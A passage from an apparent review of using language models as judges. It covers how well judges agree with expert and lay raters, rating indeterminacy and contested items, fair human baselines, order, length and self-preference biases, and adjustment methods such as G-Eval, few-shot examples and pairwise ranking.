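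Narayanan could not establish why the panels differed, but ruled out the length of the summaries and a habit of giving all four qualities the same score. Both panels received the same instructions, but the experts rated everything twice, the second time after seeing one another's first scores, while the crowdworkers rated once. SummEval reports an alpha of 0.41 among the experts in the first round and 0.71 in the second, compared with 0.49 among the crowdworkers. The experts therefore agreed less than the crowdworkers before seeing one another's scores, and some of their later agreement may come from the procedure rather than from expertise.

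The result comes from one dataset, one family of models and one prompt, and it does not show which panel was right. The test is difficult to repeat elsewhere because, of the 13 datasets Narayanan checked, only SummEval had the separate panels and system labels needed to compare single items.

In a test on health advice, GPT-4's judgments were closer to those of laypeople than to those of experts. Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues (2024), in *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs*, wrote 25 questions on diet and 25 on mental health, and had GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 answer them. Ten registered dietitians, ten clinical psychologists and ten laypeople for each field chose the better answer. GPT-4 did the same, with and without an instruction to act as an expert.

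| Agreement on the better answer | Diet | Mental health |
|---|---|---|
| Judge and specialists | 64% | 60% |
| Judge told to act as an expert, and specialists | 68% | 64% |
| Specialists with one another | 75% | 72% |
| Judge and laypeople | 80% | 80% |
| Judge told to act as an expert, and laypeople | 76% | 76% |

Guessing would give 50%. The judge's figures are all multiples of 4%, or one question in 25, which suggests that the researchers compared it with one combined verdict per question. If so, the expert instruction improved the judge's result by only one question in each field, and the gap between laypeople and specialists is four or five questions. The researchers report the gap as highly significant, but with so few questions it could be quite different on another set.

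The written reasons help explain the disagreement. One psychologist called an answer harmful because it told the user their probable disorder from a few vague symptoms. The judge often missed such problems. It also tended to rate more detailed answers as clearer, while specialists preferred short answers that a client could absorb. Szymanski and colleagues suspect that models agree more with laypeople because developers train them mostly on laypeople's preferences, but did not test this.

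The two studies had opposite results, so a team cannot assume that a judge will agree more with either experts or non-experts. In both studies, experts and non-experts rated the same items, unlike in most of the datasets where Bavaresco and colleagues found a closer match with non-experts.

### Items with more than one defensible rating

Sometimes a single rater would accept two different labels for the same item. Suppose a reader comments on a bridge closure, "Whoever planned this should be locked up." The comment is toxic if it demands prison for a council engineer and harmless if it is a figure of speech. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, call this rating indeterminacy and trace it to missing context and vague criteria. Most studies use forced choice, where a rater must pick one label. Raters can instead give a response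 set, meaning every label that could reasonably apply. A rater's standards can also change during the work, which is known as criteria drift.

In this made-up example, 100 people rate the comment, and two judges rate it 100 times each:

| | Only "toxic" fits | Only "not toxic" fits | Both fit | Answer "toxic" under forced choice | Mark "toxic" when all labels are allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
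| People | 30 | 40 | 30 | 30 | 60 |
| Judge A | 30 | 40 | 30 | 60 | 60 |
| Judge B | 30 | 70 | 0 | 30 | 30 |

When forced to choose one label, people who think both fit pick "not toxic", while Judge A picks "toxic". Forced choice therefore makes Judge A look wrong and Judge B look perfect. With response sets, Judge A matches people exactly and Judge B misses half of those who would accept "toxic". This matters to a moderator who wants to remove any comment that at least half of readers could reasonably call toxic. Based on people's response sets, this comment should be removed, but only Judge A would remove it.

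The people and Judge B give identical answers under forced choice, so no statistic based on those answers can distinguish them. Guerdan and colleagues prove more generally that researchers can work out the response sets from forced choices only if the task tells raters what to do when several labels fit, for example by adding a "maybe" option. In simulations for an early version of the study, one rating per item with this instruction led to as good a choice of judge as three ratings without it.

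Across 11 rating tasks and nine models, the judge selected using forced choice was up to 31% worse than the one selected using response sets. An earlier version with eight models gives toxic online comments as an example. Claude Sonnet 3.5 ranked first under forced choice, but it was 30% worse at matching human decisions than Mistral Small, which ranked seventh under forced choice and first under response sets.

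That reversal depends on an assumption about the raters. They had to pick one answer for each comment, with "not toxic" and "hard to say" merged into a single answer, so Guerdan and colleagues had to assume what share of those who gave the merged answer would also have accepted "toxic". In the early version, which tested five judges, the best judge changed with the assumed share. At 20%, Claude Sonnet 3.5 matched 68% of the decisions to keep or remove a comment and Mistral Small matched 52%. At 30%, Claude matched 55% and Mistral 84%. Only new ratings, with a question that allows several labels, could show which share is right.

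### Contested items

Disagreement between raters can also make a weak judge look good. Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond correlation*, sorted items by how far the human raters had agreed. One of their datasets, MNLI, contains about 10,000 pairs of sentences. For each pair, five people decided whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. The judge was Claude 3 Sonnet, and the figures are alphas:

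| Items | Share of items | People with one another | Judge with the majority label |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| All five people agreed | 58% | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| Four of five agreed | 25% | 0.39 | 0.66 |
| Three or fewer agreed | 16% | 0.04 | 0.37 |

Over the whole set, the judge seems as good as a person. It did worse than people on the clear items, and its apparent lead came from the disputed ones, where people agreed little with each other. Elangovan and colleagues got the same pattern from a program that labelled invented items at random. When two people label an item differently, a third label cannot agree with them less than they agree with each other, and it may match one of them.

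The sorting itself produces part of this pattern. People's agreement on the unanimous items is 1.00 by definition, so any judge that makes a mistake falls below it. The judge's error rate on those items is better evidence. The judge's label differed from the one all five people chose on 11% of the unanimous pairs in MNLI and 20% in SNLI, a similar dataset, and the judge was probably wrong in most of these cases.

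Elangovan and colleagues accept that some disagreement is reasonable, such as over how readable a text is. For such questions, they propose comparing the spread of the judge's ratings with the spread of people's ratings, instead of checking against one correct label. This comparison works less well when the ratings come from forced choice. Judge B in the example above would score perfectly, because its answers split 30 to 70, as people's did.

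### Single raters and pooled raters

The MNLI comparison also lacks a matched human baseline. It compares people with other individuals but compares the judge with a majority label, which is easier to agree with because personal quirks partly cancel out.

A simple model gives an idea of the size of the effect. Suppose that each rater's score is the sum of an opinion that everyone shares and a personal error, that the two vary equally, and that the errors are unrelated. Then

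correlation of one rater with the average of n others = 1 / √(2 × (1 + 1/n))

When two individual raters correlate at 0.50, one rater correlates at 0.65 with the average of five others. A judge as good as one rater would also score 0.65 against a five-person average, and a paper that compared this with the 0.50 between individual raters would wrongly report that the judge outperformed people. A matched baseline holds out each rater in turn and compares that person with the average of the rest. With five raters, this gives 0.63, close to the judge's 0.65. The alternative annotator test, a statistical procedure for deciding whether a judge can replace a rater, also holds out one person at a time.

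*When Agreement Hides Disagreement* applies this baseline to programming tasks. In one task, nine students rated the readability of 124 pieces of Java code. A held-out student had an alpha of 0.40 with the median rating of the other eight, while the judge, Mistral Large, had an alpha of 0.28 with the median of the students' ratings. The judge therefore agreed with the median less than a student did, although the sample was too small for the difference to be statistically significant. The students' alpha with one another was only 0.23, and comparing the judge with that figure would have made it seem slightly better than a student.

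In a second task, six volunteers rated how well 400 short messages explained the reason for a change to a program. On the half of the messages that raters disagreed about most, GPT-4 had an alpha of 0.63 with the pooled label, while the raters had an alpha of 0.40 with one another. GPT-4's rounded lead fell from 0.24 to an insignificant 0.06 when compared with the held-out baseline of 0.57.

A third task, rating summaries of computer code, shows that even this baseline can mislead on disputed items. One of three human raters took the judge's role, and a summary counted as disputed when the other two disagreed. On whether a summary covered what the code does, this person seemed to beat the other two by 0.48 for Java and 0.39 for Python. GPT-4 Turbo's lead on the same summaries was only 0.26 and 0.30. Any judge, human or model, has an advantage on disputed items if it plays no part in deciding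 which items count as disputed.

More recent models still fell short of people. On the same question about coverage, Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 had alphas of 0.46 to 0.59, compared with held-out baselines of 0.84 for Java and 0.75 for Python. On readability, their alphas were 0.17 to 0.19, lower than Mistral Large's. All three were given prompts from the original studies of older models, so they might do better with prompts written for them. Two methods that combine several verdicts from a smaller model reached 0.46 and 0.52 on readability, at least as good as the human alpha of 0.40.

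A judge can also agree with the average rating more closely than individual raters do when the comparison is nearly fair. *HumanAgencyBench*, by Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues (2025), tests whether chatbots support people's control over their own lives, for instance by asking what a user wants or by leaving an important decision to them. In a check of the scoring, 468 online workers rated 900 replies, with about five ratings per reply. The judge, OpenAI's o3, had an alpha of 0.583 with the workers' average. Individual workers had an average alpha of 0.320 with the average of the other workers. Both figures measure agreement with an average, and the judge's includes only one more person, so averaging explains little of the difference.

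o3 predicted the average worker's opinion of these replies better than another worker did. This supports using o3 in place of a single crowdworker, but it does not show that o3 recognises good support for human agency. Sturgeon and colleagues do not treat the workers' ratings as ground truth. When they examined disagreements themselves, they tended to side with o3, and they suggest that the workers may have lacked time or knowledge. They recommend that future studies use specialists, such as teachers for the replies meant to encourage learning. The SummEval panels show how much switching to specialists could matter.

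### Whether people and judges find the same items hard

A judge may agree with people on which summaries are good but make its errors on different ones. Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, tested this on SummEval with a method from educational testing. Their statistical model, a many-facet Rasch model, explains each score by four things:

log [P(score c + 1) / P(score c)] = summary quality − rater severity − criterion severity − threshold between c and c + 1

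In the model, a better summary makes the higher of two neighbouring scores more likely, and a stricter rater makes it less likely. Cong and colleagues fitted the model separately to the eight human raters and to 17 AI judges with at most 14 billion parameters each. They then measured how far the actual ratings were from the model's predictions. If the model predicts 4.2 for a summary's coherence and three raters give 4, 4 and 4, the average distance is 0.2. If they give 2, 5 and 5, it is 1.27, and the summary counts as much harder to judge for coherence.

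The two groups' estimates of summary quality correlated at 0.37, but their difficulty measures for single criteria correlated at only 0.15. Mixing the panels partly explains the low correlation for quality. When the researchers kept only the three experts and the seven largest judges, the rank correlation for quality rose to 0.69, while that for difficulty stayed at 0.09. Difficulty estimates based on three or eight people are noisy, which lowers any correlation, so the true overlap may be larger. Still, the low correlations don't support the idea that the same items are difficult for people and judges.

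The clearest differences were between criteria. Cong and colleagues called a rating task hard if its distance was above the group's median. Checking consistency with the article was hard for the judges in 75% of cases and for people in 51%, while rating coherence was hard for the judges in 35% and for people in 57%. Checking consistency requires comparing every claim with the source, whereas coherence is an overall impression, and people's standards for it vary. Narayanan's larger judge was also weaker on consistency. It matched the experts on relevance about as well as one expert matched the other two, but its correlation on consistency was 0.61, compared with 0.93 for an expert.

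Such differences could help a team decide which cases to send to a person. Cong and colleagues tried to use simple features of the text, such as its length and the number of digits and negations, to predict which ratings would be easy for people but hard for judges. The predictions were only modestly better than chance, scoring 0.63 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

### When human preference is the wrong standard

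Even when a question has a correct answer, people may prefer a wrong one. Tan, Zhuang and Montgomery (2024), in *JudgeBench*, therefore built a test that does not rely on human preferences. Norman and colleagues took their correctness labels from this benchmark, which is separate from JUDGE-BENCH, the similarly named collection of human-labelled datasets. Tan and colleagues made its pairs of answers from existing collections of difficult questions. Judges see each pair in both orders, according to *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025), a review of such benchmarks. In 2024, GPT-4o and many other strong models did only slightly better than guessing.

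Judges have improved greatly since then. In *JudgeProfile* (2026), several recent models scored between 71% and 94% on JudgeBench but only 59% to 66% on Arena-Expert, which uses people's votes on replies to expert-level questions. Kimi K3 had the highest score on JudgeBench, 93.5%, and the lowest on Arena-Expert, 59.0%. The Arena-Expert scores could be low because voters value something other than correctness, or because the votes are noisy. Knowing how often a second voter agrees with the first would help distinguish these explanations.

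Objective labels require somebody to know the right answer, but the strongest models now produce work that people cannot fully check. Marro, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension*, propose a test for this situation. One model writes a question and answers it, and the question stays in the test only if every other model fails to prove a fault in it or in the answer. A second model then answers the question, and the first tries to find a specific mistake in that answer, such as a step in a proof that does not follow. A panel of other models rules on the alleged mistake, and people decide when the panel is not unanimous. A person who cannot verify a 50-page proof may still be able to confirm that a counterexample refutes one step.

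Marro and colleagues tried this on mathematics with eight models. The rankings were stable and correlated with those from human-designed benchmarks. An answer can survive criticism and still be wrong if the critics are too weak to find the error. Computer-checked proofs remove part of this problem, but someone still has to confirm that the formal statement expresses the intended question.

The method also needs errors that somebody can demonstrate, and Marro and colleagues acknowledge that subjective evaluation does not provide them. An editor can prove that a summary is unfaithful by pointing to "six months" where the article has "six weeks", but nobody can prove in this way whether advice about anxiety will help its reader. One of the psychologists in the study by Szymanski and colleagues preferred a short answer because a reader with obsessive-compulsive disorder might find more information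 worrying, even if all of it was true. People still have to judge usefulness and values, and it is unsettled which people should do so. The laypeople in that study resemble the readers who would use the advice, while the psychologists know more about the harm it can do. The judge agreed with the laypeople more often.

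## Controlled experiments: changing an answer's order, length or author

Agreement studies compare a judge's verdicts with people's. In a controlled experiment, researchers instead compare the judge's own verdicts before and after changing one feature of an answer that should not matter, such as its place in the prompt, while keeping the quality the same. If the verdicts shift consistently with that feature, researchers say the judge has a bias.

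These tests can expose errors that don't show up in an average agreement score. Suppose a newspaper's staff compare 100 pairs of summaries and prefer the longer one in 85 of them, because it usually covers more of the article. A judge that only counted words would agree with the staff 85% of the time. If someone then padded the shorter summary in every pair with repetition until it was the longer one, this judge would reverse all 100 verdicts, while the staff would have little reason to change theirs.

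### Order

Zheng and colleagues ran early tests of this kind in 2023. For order, they had GPT-3.5 answer each of the 80 opening questions of MT-Bench twice, which gave them pairs of very similar answers. Three judges compared each pair in both orders:

| Judge | Same verdict in both orders | Favoured the first position | Favoured the second position |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 65.0% | 30.0% | 5.0% |
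| GPT-3.5 | 46.2% | 50.0% | 1.2% |
| Claude-v1 | 23.8% | 75.0% | 0.0% |

The prompt included an instruction not to let order influence the judgment, which seems to have helped little. With a shorter prompt that omitted this instruction and the request for an explanation, GPT-4's consistency fell only to 62.5%. Claude-v1 was also biased toward the name "Assistant A", and its consistency rose to 56.2% when the researchers renamed the assistants.

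The test was hard, since even people can't always tell two such answers apart. Order mainly affected the verdict when the answers were similar in quality. When GPT-4 compared answers from GPT-3.5 with those from the much weaker LLaMA-13B, it gave the same verdict in both orders for 98.8% of pairs.

It matters much less to recent judges. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, gave the same 439 pairs of answers to judges from 2024 and 2026. A judge may also change its verdict when it receives an identical prompt a second time, so they subtracted these chance changes:

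excess = share of verdicts that change after the swap − share that change on a plain repetition

For five models from 2026, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, the excess over changes from repetition alone was at most 6 verdicts per 100, compared with 37 for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 21 for GPT-4o. Subtracting the changes from repetition matters because they affected about 9% of verdicts for some of the 2026 judges. Norman and colleagues' figures for changed verdicts, 10% to 17%, include these chance changes.

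Answer order also affects typed decision models, a newer and cheaper kind of judge that gives a probability for each allowed answer and writes no text. Lukassen and colleagues tested eight of these models, and all eight changed some verdicts when the order of the answers changed. The worst changed 24 more verdicts per 100 than expected by chance. A user can remove this effect by asking in both orders and averaging the two probabilities, which doubles the cost.

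### Length

To test the effect of length, Zheng and colleagues took 23 answers that contained a numbered list. They had GPT-4 rephrase each list without adding information, then inserted the new items in front of the old ones. In one answer, two points on transcription and translation became four. GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 each preferred the padded version in 21 of the 23 cases, and GPT-4 did so in two. All three had called a tie when they compared two identical answers, so the padding must have changed their verdicts.

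Current judges tend to penalize padding rather than reward it. In tests by Lukassen and colleagues, all five 2026 judges marked padded answers down, while GPT-3.5 Turbo still rewarded them. CALM, the older set of bias tests from which the researchers took their items, would have missed this because it pads only the worse answer in each pair. A judge that penalizes padding then rejects an answer it should reject anyway, and looks robust. When the researchers padded the better answer instead, all five judges switched to the worse one often enough to count as biased, which the study defined as at least 5 verdicts per 100 beyond chance.

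Judges' reactions to length also depend on what the extra text contains, so a single figure for "length bias" would mix different reactions together. Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, found that GPT-4o-mini penalised obvious filler but chose the longer version every time when the extra clauses sounded authoritative and added no facts. Longer answers can also be more complete. *Judging the Judges: A Systematic Evaluation of Bias Mitigation Strategies*, an April 2026 study unrelated to the trivia study with a similar title, included pairs in which one answer was cut short. All five of its judges preferred the complete answer, with accuracies from 88% to 100%.

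### Authorship

Authorship is harder to test because it is hard to rewrite an answer in another model's style without changing its quality. Zheng and colleagues therefore compared how often each model's answers won under AI and human judges. GPT-4's answers won 10% more often when GPT-4 judged them than when people did, and Claude-v1's answers won 25% more often when Claude-v1 was the judge. But both judges also favoured some other models, and GPT-3.5 did not favour itself. The researchers could not tell whether the judges preferred their own answers.

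Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, addressed the problem with statistics. Nine models answered 596 prompts, which produced 5,364 outputs. Three trained raters scored every output on six criteria, including helpfulness and faithfulness, and the same nine models then acted as judges. The researchers explained each judge's scores with a regression:

judge's score = constant + judge's leniency + β × human score + γ (if the judge wrote the output) + λ (if a relative wrote it) + adjustment for the criterion + error

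A relative is another model from the same family, such as an older Claude model. β measures how strongly the judge's scores follow the human ones. γ is the self-preference, the extra score the judge gives its own output over one that people rated equally good. In the researchers' illustration, β is 0.8 and γ is 0.25. If people give the judge's output and another model's output 0.5 each, the judge gives its own 0.65 and the other 0.40.

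γ can't be estimated without the human scores, because the judge's scores alone don't show whether it favors its own outputs. It may score them higher because they are better, or it may favor them even while giving every model the same average, if its own outputs are worse.

γ was positive for both GPT models and for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and close to zero for two older Claude models. Llama 3 8B marked its own outputs down, mainly on faithfulness. The GPT and Claude judges also favoured their relatives. The effects were small, at around 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1, but most average scores lay between 0.90 and 1.0. The difference between GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet was itself only about 0.02, so self-preference could decide which of them ranked first.

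These estimates depend on the human scores, and the raters' average alpha was only 0.28, partly because most outputs received high marks. If GPT-4o's outputs were better than the noisy scores suggest, the regression would count some of the unmeasured quality as self-preference. Spiliopoulou and colleagues acknowledge that their estimates may be too high for this reason. The pattern held when they controlled for length and when they replaced the human scores with those of judges from another model family. The second check is weaker if models share preferences that people do not.

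A model that gets a difficult question wrong may also favour its own answer when it acts as judge, because it probably can't recognise the mistake. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) therefore proposes measuring how often the judge votes for a wrong answer from an equally capable model, and using that rate as a baseline. Votes for the judge's own wrong answers count as self-preference only to the extent that they exceed this baseline.

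Recent models still show this preference. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, answer 620 questions from practising doctors and then rank all eight answers to each question without seeing which model wrote them. Each model ranked its own answers higher than the other seven models did, by an average of 1.22 positions. No doctor ranked the answers, so the study can't show which ranking was right. If a model rates a certain drug as the best treatment, it will recommend that drug and also give high ranks to answers that recommend it. Compared with the other models' rankings, this would look like favouritism even if the model were right about the drug.

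Researchers can at least change the label on an answer. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, had judges score selections instead of written text, which removed differences in style. Without labels, self-preference disappeared. When the researchers added labels, judges raised the scores of selections marked as their own and lowered those marked as another's, regardless of who had made them. By contrast, Ansari and colleagues found that revealing the models' names slightly weakened self-preference, by 0.09 positions. The results may conflict because judges respond differently to "yours" than to a model's name, but the tasks also differed.

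Hiding the names removed the preference in the selections but not in the medical answers, so the preference may depend on something in the text. This is consistent with *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), in which judges favoured their own outputs more clearly when they recognised them, particularly in coding.

### When a preference counts as a bias

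A judge can prefer longer answers for a good reason. In the opening example, the staff liked longer summaries because they covered more of the article, and a judge that preferred them for the same reason would be right. Bias is therefore better defined as the difference between the effect a feature has on a judge's verdicts and the effect it should have under the criterion. The correct effect of order is zero, but the correct effect of length depends on the task, and researchers usually have to estimate it from human labels.

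Xu and colleagues prove that the judge's verdicts can't supply this estimate. They start from a standard model of pairwise comparison:

log-odds that the judge picks A = (quality of A − quality of B) + c × (length of A − length of B) + κ

Here c is the judge's liking for length and κ its liking for whichever answer comes first. Suppose that, after allowing for order, a judge picks a long summary over a short one 73% of the time, which corresponds to log-odds of 1. If the long summary is one unit longer, all of these explanations fit:

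| Quality of the long summary minus quality of the short one | Liking for length (c) | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| −1 | 2 | 1 |

In the first row, the judge is right and has no bias. In the last, the short summary is better, but the judge's bias toward length hides this. Adding more summaries does not distinguish these cases. However many there are, if every summary's quality rises in proportion to its length and c falls by the same amount, the model predicts the same verdicts. In tests with real judges, 26 times as many comparisons added no information about c.

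When researchers test order, they can show the same pair in both orders and estimate κ from the verdicts alone. But each summary has only one length and each output has only one author, so *Play Favorites* needed human scores.

A program meant to remove length bias using only the verdicts must therefore assume something about how length relates to quality. It usually assumes the two are unrelated and treats any link between length and winning as bias. Xu and colleagues first tested this assumption on data where it was true. They assembled answers about the Moon from true and false statements, then padded half of the answers, chosen independently of quality. The correction raised the share of the five best answers that Llama 3.1 8B ranked in its top five from 50% to 82%. Four other inexpensive judges improved by 20 to 27 percentage points, while most of the stronger models had no errors to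 correct.

On SummEval, the collection of news summaries with two panels of raters, the assumption was false. Longer summaries tended to get higher human scores, and the fitted length coefficient was 0.79. Correcting for the apparent preference for length lowered the share of the best summaries found from 52% to 43%. This test covered only 20 articles, but the researchers' simulations explain why the share fell. In them, the correction helped less as the correlation between length and quality rose, and it began to do harm when that correlation was somewhere between 0.22 and 0.60, depending mostly on the strength of the judge's bias and the number of items. Even with a simulated judge that had no bias, the correction lowered the share of top answers found from 86% to 79%.

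Human labels can show whether a correction is justified. LLMBar is a set of answer pairs with human-checked verdicts, and some of its subsets pair a good answer with a worse but more attractive one. In one such subset, GPT-4o-mini preferred the longer answer in 40% of pairs, although the longer one was better in only 13%. A correction for length and formatting raised its agreement with the human verdicts from 58% to 86%. On ordinary pairs, where length was a fair guide to quality, the correction made almost no difference. The researchers had fitted the correction to the human verdicts, so it could learn when length was misleading. With other methods that start from human labels, such as multicalibration, researchers also don't have to guess whether a correction is justified.

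In *Play Favorites*, the AI judges gave longer outputs higher scores, but this link almost disappeared once the regression included the human scores. The judges' apparent preference for longer outputs mostly reflected quality that the human raters had also seen.

### When removing a bias removes a distinction

Many users tell the judge to ignore a feature. Zhao, Wang and Chen (2026) tested this with citations in *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention*. They gave judges pairs of answers with the same content, one of which also displayed source titles and citation markers, so the right verdict was a tie. On questions that require facts from several documents, GPT-5.5 chose the version with citations 86% of the time, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V4-Flash chose it about half the time. Stricter instructions changed most of these verdicts to ties.

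The researchers then tested the judges on 100 pairs with a real but moderate difference. Both answers reached the correct conclusion, but one omitted or weakened a necessary step in the supporting evidence. The weaker answer was the one with citations. Two annotators independently preferred the other answer in 91 pairs. Under a prompt that put correctness first, Claude chose the better answer in only 71.5% of comparisons and DeepSeek in 79%, and both called the rest ties. Under the strictest prompt, included as a stress test, Claude and DeepSeek chose the better answer in 11% to 15% of comparisons and GPT-5.5 in 2%.

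A check with plainly wrong answers would not have revealed the loss, since the judges still got at least 93% of those right. Not every tie is a mistake, because the annotators also called mostly ties on another 100 pairs with smaller differences. If a prompt tells a judge to put correctness first, the judge may be following its instructions when it calls two correct answers equal. In that case the prompt has changed the criterion from the one the annotators used.

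Zhao and colleagues restored the judges' ability to tell the better answer from the worse one by splitting the task into two requests. The first removes the citations and records each answer's conclusion, reasoning and missing support, and the second compares these records. The three judges then chose the better answer in 97% to 100% of comparisons. The method costs five to six times as much as a single request, and the first step may already include some of the judging, because it records what each answer lacks.

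### What still needs human labels

Xu and colleagues offer two ways to investigate a judge's preference for longer answers. One is to collect a few trusted labels, from people or a stronger judge, and apply the length correction only if the corrected ranking agrees with those labels at least as well as the uncorrected one. With ten or more labels, this rule never applied a harmful correction in their tests. It was also cautious. Even with 40 labels, it applied the correction in only 59% of the cases where length was irrelevant.

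The other way is to write the same content at two lengths and have the judge compare the versions. Their quality is equal by design, so it cancels out of the formula, leaving only the effects of length and order on the judge's choice. The padded lists of 2023 were a simple form of this test. It needs no human verdicts on the pairs, but it assumes that the two versions are equally good, and a reader new to biology might find a second explanation of transcription useful.

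Other alterations raise the same doubt. Lukassen and colleagues used answers that GPT-4-Turbo had rewritten in a cheerful, sad, angry or fearful tone, and the 2026 judges reacted to tone at least as much as the older ones. Some rewrites changed almost every judge's verdict and others changed almost none, perhaps because some had also made the answer less clear. The 2026 judges were also less likely to prefer the better answer when it contained invented citations. Some of these citations were implausible, and a careful reader might react the same way. The researchers collected no new human ratings of the altered answers, and they note that only human judgements could show whether the rewrites had changed more than the tone.

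## Tests of methods that adjust a judge without retraining it

Human labels can help correct a judge as well as test it. Most teams cannot retrain their judge, but they can change the prompt, how they ask for a verdict, or what they do with the verdict. To test an adjustment, researchers usually split the human-labelled items in two. They fit the adjustment on one part and measure how well the judge matches people on the other part, the held-out items. A newspaper with 200 labelled summaries might fit on 50 and test on the other 150. If it tested on the same 50, the adjustment could look good only because it fitted chance patterns in those labels.

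Some adjustments change only the procedure and have nothing to fit, so they need human labels only for the test.

### Written steps and weighted scores

*G-Eval* (Liu, Iter and colleagues, 2023) proposed an early procedure of this kind. The inputs are a task description, a criterion with its definition, the article and the summary. The model first turns the definition into a list of evaluation steps. For coherence, these include finding the article's main points and checking whether the summary presents them in a logical order. The researchers add the steps to the prompt, and the model fills in a score from 1 to 5.

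Judges usually answer in whole numbers, and one number often dominates, so many summaries tie. G-Eval therefore multiplies each possible rating r by the probability p(r) that the model gives it, and adds up the results:

score = 1 × p(1) + 2 × p(2) + 3 × p(3) + 4 × p(4) + 5 × p(5)

GPT-4 did not reveal its probabilities at the time, so the researchers ran each request 20 times and counted the answers. In this made-up example, two summaries have the same most common rating but different scores:

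| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Most common rating | G-Eval score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First summary | 1 | 2 | 10 | 6 | 1 | 3 | 3.20 |
| Second summary | 2 | 6 | 10 | 2 | 0 | 3 | 2.60 |

For the first summary, the probabilities are 0.05, 0.10, 0.50, 0.30 and 0.05, so the weighted sum is 0.05 + 0.20 + 1.50 + 1.20 + 0.25 = 3.20.

On SummEval, G-Eval with GPT-4 had an average rank correlation of 0.514 with human ratings, compared with 0.474 for the best earlier metric, a smaller model built for evaluation. (The figures for the four criteria average 0.536, so the published average may contain an error.) The two new elements contributed little, since the correlation was still 0.502 without the probabilities and 0.500 without the generated steps. Replacing GPT-4 with GPT-3.5 made a larger difference, lowering the correlation to 0.401.

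A finer score also doesn't change what the judge prefers. Liu, Iter and colleagues had GPT-4 score summaries by freelance writers and by GPT-3.5. GPT-4 gave GPT-3.5's summaries higher scores on average, even when human judges preferred the writers' summaries.

### Worked examples from human labels

Another way to convey people's standards to a judge is to put a few labelled examples in its prompt. Van den Burg, Suzuki and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Aligning Black-box Language Models with Human Judgments*. They gave three models one example for each possible label, using only items on which the human raters had agreed. Across 29 rating tasks, average agreement with people rose by about 1% for two of the models and fell by 1.4% for the third, but results on single tasks changed far more. On SummEval, the examples raised Claude 3 Sonnet's accuracy on fluency from 4.5% to 35.6% but lowered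 Mixtral 8x7B's accuracy on consistency from 69% to 12%. The researchers suspect that the models found the longer prompts harder to follow.

*Bridging Human and LLM Judgments* (2025) also found that examples performed poorly when human labels were scarce. Statistical corrections of the judge's output, including ordinary logistic regression, consistently beat the raw verdicts.

A better choice of examples might improve those results. *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) used 97 short stories that people had rated on five qualities, such as empathy and engagement. The researchers set aside a fifth of the stories, grouped them by their pattern of scores, and took representative stories from the groups as examples, so that these covered different kinds of rating. They tried several models with five, seven or ten examples and chose the best combination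 for each quality.

On the remaining stories, the resulting judge's scores had a correlation of 0.644 with the average human ratings. An earlier study had reached about 0.51 with GPT-4o and no examples. The two studies used different models, so the examples may explain only part of the gain. The researchers also chose the best combinations on the same stories they used to calculate the 0.644, so they say the figure is likely optimistic.

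### Ranking through pairwise comparisons

A judge's assessments can be closer to people's when it compares texts than when it scores them. *Aligning with Human Judgement* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) therefore builds rankings entirely from comparisons. The method takes a set of texts and a judge that gives the probability that one text is better than another.

Comparing every pair would take 120 comparisons for 16 summaries and almost 500,000 for 1,000 stories. The method avoids most of these by using merge sort, which needs at most 49 comparisons for 16 summaries. Merge sort first sorts small groups of texts, then merges two sorted lists at a time by repeatedly comparing the best remaining text from each and taking the better one.

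Merge sort can go wrong because a judge's preferences don't always fit into one consistent order. When the judge is nearly undecided, the method keeps both orders and continues with each. At the end, it selects the ranking with the highest product of the probabilities for neighbouring texts.

Suppose the judge has already ranked A above C with a probability of 0.90 and now has to place B. It prefers B to A with a probability of only 0.55. Plain merge sort would put B first and never compare it with C. The wider search also tries A first, compares B with C, and finds that the judge prefers C with a probability of 0.90:

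| Ranking | Product |
|---|---|
| B, A, C | 0.55 × 0.90 = 0.50 |
| A, C, B | 0.90 × 0.90 = 0.81 |

The method chooses A, C, B and so avoids a mistake that one weak preference would have caused.

Liu, Zhou and colleagues tested it on news summaries and stories, and compared it with direct scoring and their own version of G-Eval. These are some of the rank correlations with human ratings:

| Judge and task | Direct scoring | G-Eval | Pairwise ranking |
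|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo, coherence (SummEval) | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.53 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, complexity of stories | 0.38 | 0.41 | 0.49 |
| Llama 2 7B, coherence (Newsroom) | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.43 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, consistency (SummEval) | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.45 |
| Mistral 7B, complexity of stories | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.31 |

Llama 2 7B gained most, since its scores for these summaries were almost useless but its comparisons were informative. Consistency was an exception because 86.7% of the summaries had the top human score, which left little to rank. The small models also gained little on stories, perhaps because a prompt with two long stories was too difficult for them or because they favoured longer stories.

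To decide how many of the 16 summaries are fit to print, the newspaper still needs scores whose meaning matches its own scale.

### Translating the judge's labels

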